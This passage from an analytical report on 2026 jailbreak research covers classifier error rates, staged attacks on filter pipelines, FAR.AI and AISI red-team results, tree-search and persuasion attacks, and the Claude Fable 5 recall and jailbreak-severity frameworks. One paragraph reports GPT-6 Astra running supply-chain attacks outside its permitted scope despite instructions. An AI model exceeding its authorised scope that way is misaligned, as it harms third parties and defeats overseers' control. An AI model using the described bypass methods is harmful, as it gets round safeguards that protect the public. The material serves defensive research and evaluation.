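| Attacks: rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe handles long prompts well but misses about a quarter of the attacks that build up over a conversation and over two-fifths of those rewritten as stories. Its overall error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, makes it look more reliable against these attacks than it is, because that figure is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. That weighting makes sense for a company whose users are nearly all harmless, but it means the overall error cannot be read as the share of attacks that get through.

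Using the probe and Flash together works better than using either alone. The probe classifies the clear cases and sends the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. The combined error was slightly lower than Flash's, although the margins of error overlap, and the cost was about a fiftieth of Flash's.

Google has used these findings to put probes into its public Gemini products. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Even the test with stories used a fairly weak attack, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request only once and did not learn from the probe's decisions. Anthropic claims that a model's internal states are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. That may be true, but these results give little support for relying on it.

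### Known attacks against whole pipelines

Most jailbreak research measures whether an attack beats a model alone, but customers of AI companies usually use a model with filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten published attacks on seven models with filters included, using 417 harmful requests. Each prompt and reply was checked with six detectors, and an attack had to get both the prompt and the reply past the detector.

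Many attacks with high success rates against models rarely got past the classifiers. One that succeeded 98% of the time on the open model Mistral-7B got only 8% of its attempts past Llama Guard and 1% past o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a detector. Crescendo, which approaches the forbidden request gradually, succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4o, but only 4% of its attempts got past Llama Guard. These pass rates include attempts that the model itself refused, so the success rate against the model and classifier together would be lower still.

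Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested, and that earlier studies may have exaggerated the practical danger. A filter could detect every attack by blocking everything, so they also tested the filters on the plain harmful requests and on 417 harmless requests about the same topics, such as one about the history of bombs to match one about making them.

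| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard's success against jailbreaks is therefore not evidence that filters help. The results for Llama Guard and o3 do count as evidence, since both let most of the harmless requests through. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost almost one cent per conversation, so screening ten million conversations a day would cost $96,000 a day.

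Filters look much weaker when an attacker prepares for them. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter pipeline strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless test requests cut the success rate of known attacks to 0% on a dataset of catastrophic requests. But a staged attack designed to beat such pipelines succeeded 71% of the time, or 33% when the researchers developed it on a different pipeline.

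The two studies are compatible because they tested different attackers. Most of the attacks that Xin and colleagues used were designed to beat a model without filters, so they were not built to look harmless to a classifier. A staged attacker deliberately targets each layer. Multiplying three 10% failure rates to get 0.1% assumes that an attack gets past each layer by luck. An attacker who can find a way past each layer and combine those methods raises all three rates, and their product can come close to 1.

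A pipeline can therefore be very good at stopping people who copy jailbreaks from the internet but much worse at stopping a skilled team. Most people who try jailbreaks probably copy them, so such a pipeline is still worth having. The attack developed on another pipeline is especially worrying because the provider can't see most of the work and ban the attacker.

### What false positives cost

A small error rate affects many people on a popular service. If users send ten million harmless requests a day, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.5% of them blocks 50,000.

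Most blocked requests will also be harmless if attacks are rare. Suppose users send another 1,000 harmful requests a day and the classifier catches 950 (95%). The next table shows what happens at several false positive rates, with the classifier catching 950 attacks in each case.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
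| 44% | 4,400,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 16% |

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 98 of every 100 blocked requests come from people who did nothing wrong. A company that banned everyone its classifier flagged would lose far more honest customers than attackers. It would instead have to look for repeated flags or have people review the flagged conversations, which would be a lot of work at 50,000 a day.

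The mistakes also mostly affect certain users. The preferred Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. If each decision were independent, someone who asked 50 such questions a day would have about a 97% chance of at least one false alarm each day. Anthropic's chemical weapons classifiers likewise made more mistakes on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Classifiers are often most inconvenient for people who could use the model to make others safer, such as programmers looking for flaws in their own code.

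Adding layers makes a system harder to attack, but it also increases the number of harmless requests blocked, because any one layer can block a request by mistake. Three filters that each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests, independently of one another, would together block about 1.5%, or 150,000 out of ten million requests a day. Staged designs avoid many of these errors because a request flagged at the first stage gets a second check instead of being refused. At the rates Anthropic measured, about 550,000 of ten million requests would go to the second classifier, and the system would refuse about 5,000.

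Developers can also accept more false positives where the possible harm is severe, as Anthropic did when it built a safety margin into the classifier it added to Claude Fable 5. The right threshold depends on how much damage a missed attack could do, how many people a stricter filter would block, and whether those people could get the help they need elsewhere.

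## Independent tests of the 2026 frontier models

When developers test their own safeguards, they choose the questions and decide what counts as a success, so their figures can't show whose models are hardest to jailbreak. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from four companies and published the results in July 2026 as the *AI Security Leaderboard*. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But UK government researchers found universal jailbreaks in every round of their tests on GPT-5.6 Sol that summer.

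### The same 1,500 attacks on every model

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document that the model has to complete. The others strengthen such an attack, and include false claims of authority, encodings, and follow-up messages sent after the model's first reply. The researchers combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 attacks. One experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) chose the combinations for another 500.

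The attacks used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons, and hacking. Half of the requests were for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half were plainly harmful.

Trying every attack on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set. An attack that only just meets this standard has about a 97% chance of passing the first screen, so the screening probably missed few universal attacks.

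The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain. The costs are estimates for an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's software.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
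| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In total, there were 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. An expert with that much experience would hardly need to search, so even $58 probably overstates the cost for an expert.

FAR.AI also tested three slightly older models. It found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. Random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3, so the newer version was not safer overall, although the ten biology jailbreaks that expert guidance had found on Grok 4.3 were gone. The security company F5 (2026) likewise put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

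### What finding none means

Suppose that a random attack has a probability *p* of being universal against Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 such attacks all fail to be universal is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

so the result rules out rates above about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. This is a low rate, but the building blocks can make more than 100 million attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. (This is only a rough illustration, because the researchers spread their sample evenly over the 23 blocks that carry a request.) The calculation doesn't apply to the 500 expert-guided attacks, because they weren't a random sample of anything. They are still useful evidence, since the same 500 worked so well on the other two models.

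*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the $14,000 is an estimated lower bound on the cost of this kind of search, not a sum that FAR.AI spent.

The 0.3% also covers only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The test therefore excluded the attacks most likely to succeed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

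Scoring errors may also have hidden some successes. When people checked 600 replies, the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If these misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and would not count as universal. In biology, the judges missed about a third, so even an attack that always worked would average about 67%. The misses can't be that even, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did count as universal in biology. But the counts are probably too low, and a model with no universal jailbreaks on this measure could still have some that work most of the time. Timm and colleagues say that the errors don't change the comparison between models, which seems right when one model has 448 universal jailbreaks and another has none.

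### GPT-5.6 Sol under expert attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds before its release on 9 July 2026. After each round, OpenAI tried to fix what AISI had found. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them.

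The two tests differed in almost everything except the model.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker could see | The model's replies | Also the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and the classifiers' live verdicts |
| Attacks | The same fixed set for every model | Developed against this system over several rounds |
| Tasks | Answering questions in five domains | Included long hacking tasks |
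| Result | No universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

Real attackers can't see the classifiers' verdicts or read the monitor's reasoning, so they would probably need longer than AISI did. FAR.AI also tested the model in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks that AISI reported, so its attacks may have faced better safeguards. But AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks, and the two groups' results had differed in the same way on the earlier GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on that model, while AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

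Six hours of an expert's time costs much less than $14,000, so FAR.AI's lower bound is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would spend, even allowing for AISI's extra access.

Hacking may have been the weak point partly because the monitoring system was worse at detecting high-risk material in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI reported that, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system caught 80.6% of such material in cybersecurity, compared with 94.8% in biology.

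Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks than universal ones, because a serious hacking attack takes the model dozens or hundreds of steps, and each might need its own narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak can work for every step, and AISI's universal jailbreak worked on long tasks.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 AI chip. With the safeguards running, the best jailbreak it found let the model complete 10% of the tasks on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill. After further fixes, the model completed none. The 0% is a static result, since OpenAI was retesting an attack it had just learned to block.

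### How long experts need

AISI began attacking models before companies put much work into protecting them. In tests from May 2024, four leading chatbots gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the institute repeated basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Success rates that high make it hard to compare safeguards, and AISI researchers have since used the time they need to find a universal jailbreak as a rough measure of how strong the safeguards are.

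In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies compares two models released six months apart. The team jailbroke the earlier one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The later one took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, but the team had still jailbroken every model it had tried. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also found that the time needed had risen from minutes to several hours and that every system remained open to some kind of bypass.

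Together with these figures, six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol are only weak evidence that the time needed to jailbreak a model stopped rising in 2026. The time depends on which requests the attacker wants answered. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for requests about biological weapons but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. If hacking was among those other kinds, six hours would be a large improvement. The attackers have also become better. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress, so the time could stay constant while both sides improve.

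The evidence is better on what made the safeguards stronger. Davies credits deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers. Some researchers had expected more intelligent models to recognise malicious requests by themselves. More capable models were a little harder to break in a public competition that AISI helped run, but the effect was small compared with the 40-fold increase in time. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol fit Davies's explanation, because without its outside safeguards the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. FAR.AI's results also fit, because Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke easily despite being their companies' flagship models. Results also varied between companies in AISI's tests, where some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

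### Attacks on one request at a time

An attacker who wants one answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak. Nicola Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, measured how often automated attacks succeed on individual requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, he tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with HackAgent, a tool his lab develops. The 7,826 requests covered ten kinds of harm, from insults and misinformation to hacking and child abuse.

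The tests used two of the attacks, tree search and one-shot persuasion, on all three models. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones for up to three steps, guided by the target's replies. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model gets a single attempt, in which it rewrites the request using persuasion methods that work on people. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five judges voted that it was.

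| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

The "answered" rows leave out attempts that got an empty reply. Fable 5 gave empty replies to almost half of the prompts, and on the rest, tree search worked about as often as it did on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent strength against tree search comes from declining to reply.

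The rates for all attempts are better for comparing how often an attacker gets what he wants. An empty reply gives the attacker nothing, so for a company worried about misuse it is a success. The conditional rates are less fair as a comparison because each model answered a different selection of prompts. If Fable 5 returned empty replies to the most suspicious prompts, the remaining ones were better disguised, and a higher success rate on them would be expected. The conditional rates still help to explain why the models differ, and they show that empty replies can't account for the differences under persuasion.

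Fable 5.1 did much worse than Fable 5 against persuasion, but Franco tested it with a newer attacking model. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for persuasion and tree search. He also argues that it should not have made Fable 5.1 safer on any topic, yet tree search succeeded about half as often on child safety as it had on Fable 5. The second argument is fairly good, but the first is weaker because persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, so a better writer might help it most. Franco treats the direction of the change as more certain than its size. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show how much of the change came from the attacker.

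Slightly over half of the tree-search successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first of three steps. If every step had the same small chance of success on every request, each would produce about a third of the successes, so additional attempts helped less than that assumption predicts. The search seems to succeed almost at once on some requests and hardly ever on others.

Franco confirmed 393 harmful answers from Fable 5 under tree search alone, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on the same model. Both findings can be true because Franco counted any success on a single request and FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks. Companies also protect many of Franco's topics less heavily than weapons and hacking. On cybersecurity, tree search succeeded in only 0.6% of attempts against Fable 5, and persuasion succeeded in none.

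### Whether a jailbroken model keeps its abilities

A jailbreak can make a model less accurate, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored lower under two disguised attacks. Some developers have hoped that this loss would protect against attacks that get past every other defense.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models. The team, from Anthropic, took 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced outsiders who had attacked real safeguards, and applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. If a model scores *a* normally and *j* when jailbroken, the tax is

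(*a* − *j*) / *a*

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks were ciphers, and the stronger models could decode several that Haiku could not.

Multiple-choice questions make the tax look smaller than it is, because a model can get some of them right by guessing. If a model's score falls from 60% to 40% on questions with four options, the tax is 33%. But guessing would score 25%, so the model has lost 20 of the 35 points it had above chance, or 57%. The same correction for a fall from 90% to 83% raises the tax only from 8% to 11%. Weak models may therefore lose more than Zhu and colleagues report, but the conclusion about strong models holds.

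The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need reasoning than on those that need recall. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% of its performance on a longer task that it carried out by itself. Hacking also usually takes many steps, but the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on it. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

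The most worrying result in Zhu and colleagues' study concerns Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that needs no access to a system's internals. It keeps adjusting a piece of text in front of the question until the classifier lets both through. The question stays the same, so the model can ignore the added text and answer normally, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. On 25 harmful biology prompts, between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the Claude model. Those figures include any exchanges that passed because Claude had refused to answer, so they are an upper limit on how often the attack got a harmful answer. The attack must also send many prompts that the classifier blocks, which a provider might notice. Timm and colleagues give it as an example of the kind of attack they left out, and Zhu and colleagues did not try it on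 Claude Fable 5.

A jailbreak that preserves a model's abilities becomes more dangerous as those abilities grow. AISI has tested two newer OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled. This shows what a complete jailbreak could make available, but not how hard one would be to find. The models had to take over the research section of a simulated company network that had strong protections and no deliberately planted route in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing. But nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

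GPT-6 Astra may also do damage that its user hasn't asked for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber classifiers off, the model completed an attack on simulated software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured the model's own behaviour and involved no jailbreak, but it shows that the same classifiers have to guard against both the user and the model.

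### A proof that some prompt always works

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, has published a proof that no amount of patching can remove every jailbreak. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* summarises the result, which appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. If *G* is a set of guardrails and *x* is a prompt, the claim is that

for every finite *G*, there is some *x* that makes the model disregard *G*

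The prompt depends on the guardrails, so the proof does not show that one prompt defeats every system. A developer who discovers *x* can add a rule against it, but the enlarged set of rules is still finite, so some other prompt defeats the new set.

Vassilev builds on the incompleteness theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that if a list of axioms is free of contradictions and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the longer list will then have another such statement. In Vassilev's argument, the guardrails take the place of the axioms.

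Such a result can hold only if the guardrails must let useful requests through, because a single rule that blocks everything is finite and no prompt gets past it. The argument presumably also needs an unlimited supply of possible prompts. Real models limit the length of their input, so in principle a finite list could label every possible prompt safe or unsafe. But nobody could write such a list, and language offers so many ways to hide a purpose that assuming unlimited prompts seems harmless.

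The more important limitation is that the proof shows that a prompt exists but not how to find it. A four-digit bicycle lock and a 128-bit encryption key can both be guessed, but guessing takes at most 10,000 attempts for the lock and up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the key, so people trust the key to protect their bank accounts. Similarly, the proof applies equally to Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, but FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of breaking them differ by a factor of more than 100.

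Vassilev accepts that guardrails cannot be perfect and recommends that developers keep attacking their own systems, update the guardrails after each jailbreak they find, and prepare to limit the damage from the attacks they miss. His aim, as quoted by Help Net Security, is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources."

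## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks by severity

If developers can't stop every jailbreak, they and governments need a way to decide which ones are serious. They had not agreed on one by June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models over one reported jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor but took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. AI companies have since drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks, and the Fable 5 case is a useful test of it.

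### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Amazon, whose cloud service offers Claude to customers, had soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a digest of American press reports, cites Politico's report that Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on 11 June. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traces the government's reaction to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, but a Reuters source said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns,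 according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative, since one of Politico's sources said the government had asked for its feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to see when Fable 5 would stop responding, lost access at 9:59 pm.

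Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day.

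### What the bypass produced

The most detailed account of the bypass is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, did not mention the exploit code. It described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known.

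Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. It reports that many of them, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5. If this is right, an attacker could have got everything in the reported results from other models without a jailbreak.

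Anthropic is the only source for this comparison and for the description of the flaws as minor. It doesn't say how many attempts each model had, or whether the testers pointed the models to the faulty code. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising one in a short extract.

A bigger problem is that the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If the codebase contained only easy flaws, weaker models would match Fable 5 however badly its safeguards had failed. To learn what the bypass could unlock, someone would have to use it on harder code and see whether Fable 5 outperformed the other models. Anthropic's published comparison therefore can't establish its claim that the bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

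More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions, and the number of signatories later passed 100. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, they argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding security flaws but not uniquely good. This is plausible for routine work but hard to accept for the most difficult work, because Anthropic itself claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

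### The dispute over the order

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter but described its reasons differently. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times).

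The law Lutnick used probably explains the difference. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says one of the two provisions in the letter applies when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a foreign military-intelligence user. Lutnick may therefore have stated the risk the provision requires without giving his evidence for it. Anthropic also said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

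Other accounts of the episode also conflict. The table compares the versions from Anthropic, or from people close to it, with those from officials and other press reports. The first row draws on CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*, and the other rows draw on the reports already named.

| Question | Anthropic or people close to it | Officials or other reports |
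|---|---|---|
| Which model did the other company break? | Fable 5 | Mythos |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | 90 minutes to withdraw the model | Nearly 24 hours of requests to withdraw it voluntarily |
| Had the government agreed to the release? | It tested Fable 5 and approved it | Anthropic didn't wait for a planned government clearinghouse |
| Had a group linked to China used the method? | Officials never raised this with Anthropic | Officials suspected it, on unclear evidence |

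The first disagreement may matter little, because a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would give the user roughly what Mythos 5 offers. This is also the best argument for the government's caution. Anthropic had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and withheld the model from wide release. Officials who learned that a large technology company had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards couldn't easily tell within a day whether the bypass was limited.

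Officials also say they tried a milder remedy first. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials imposed the controls reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the concerns. Politico reports that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow and not a general failure of the safeguards.

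Anthropic mainly objected to the standard, saying that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new model. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. An article in The Decoder likewise argues that people can break any model, so the government should consider how severe a breach is and how quickly the company responds. Independent tests support Anthropic's objection to the standard, since even the best-protected models have some weaknesses, but they don't show whether this particular jailbreak was harmless.

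An export control was also an odd tool for the purpose. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy can, but the order would have let Anthropic keep serving the American while locking out its own Canadian and British researchers. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out". Export lawyers doubted that the order was legal, because customers use the models remotely and the existing rules don't control remote access.

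Anthropic and the US government already had little trust in each other. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This dispute may help explain why they couldn't agree on what the jailbreak meant, though it doesn't show that the jailbreak was a pretext.

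### The repair and its price

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained another classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

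The 99% comes from a static test, so it doesn't show how long someone would need to find a variation that works. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the exploit. If that test is right, this repair does little to keep those results from an attacker. It is more useful if the bypass could have reached abilities that only Fable 5 has, but Anthropic denies that it could.

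### The safety margin

The reported technique reached what Anthropic calls the safety margin, which consists of requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a margin limits jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, only requests that normally score above 0.6 are dangerous, and a disguise lowers any request's score by 0.3. If the classifier blocks everything scoring above 0.5, the disguise lets through requests that normally score up to 0.8, including dangerous ones. If it blocks everything scoring above 0.2, the same disguise lets through only requests that normally score up to 0.5, none of which are dangerous.

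The stricter classifier also blocks undisguised requests that score between 0.2 and 0.5, all of which are safe. Anthropic knew that this would annoy users but accepted it so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. A better disguise, one that lowers scores by 0.5, would still let through requests that normally score up to 0.7, some of them dangerous.

### Three grades of jailbreak

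Anthropic grades jailbreaks as minor, narrow harmful or universal, according to what they unlock. A minor jailbreak lets through requests that are within the safety margin or only slightly beyond it, while a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic graded every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. FAR.AI later tested the model with fixed attacks and also found no universal jailbreak.

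Whether Amazon's finding was minor is debatable, even under Anthropic's own rules. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. On this list, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find counts as low-risk work, much of which falls in the safety margin. But exploit development counts as high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report therefore fit the minor grade, while the exploit code looks more like a narrow harmful jailbreak.

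The grades mostly describe which behaviours the attack unlocked, but a useful rating also needs to consider how much the output helps an attacker. On the second point, Anthropic could reply that an exploit is hardly dangerous if any of eight other models can write it, and that may be true.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks when it brought Fable 5 back, and published a fuller draft in July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to decide which software flaws to fix first.

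In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the last two likelihood.

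| Score | What earns 0 | What earns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model hacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target and can't be adapted | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of hacking without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
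| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework adds the scores and converts the total into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so even a famous jailbreak that any novice can use gets a low rating if it offers attackers nothing new. The Forum says that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that companies should deal with it through their usual policies.

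Anthropic's July draft handles this similarly. If a finding scores zero for capability gain, the scoring ends and the finding counts as informational. Otherwise, the four scores produce a provisional level that reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

Other ways of rating jailbreaks leave capability gain out. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, gives a formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

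score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

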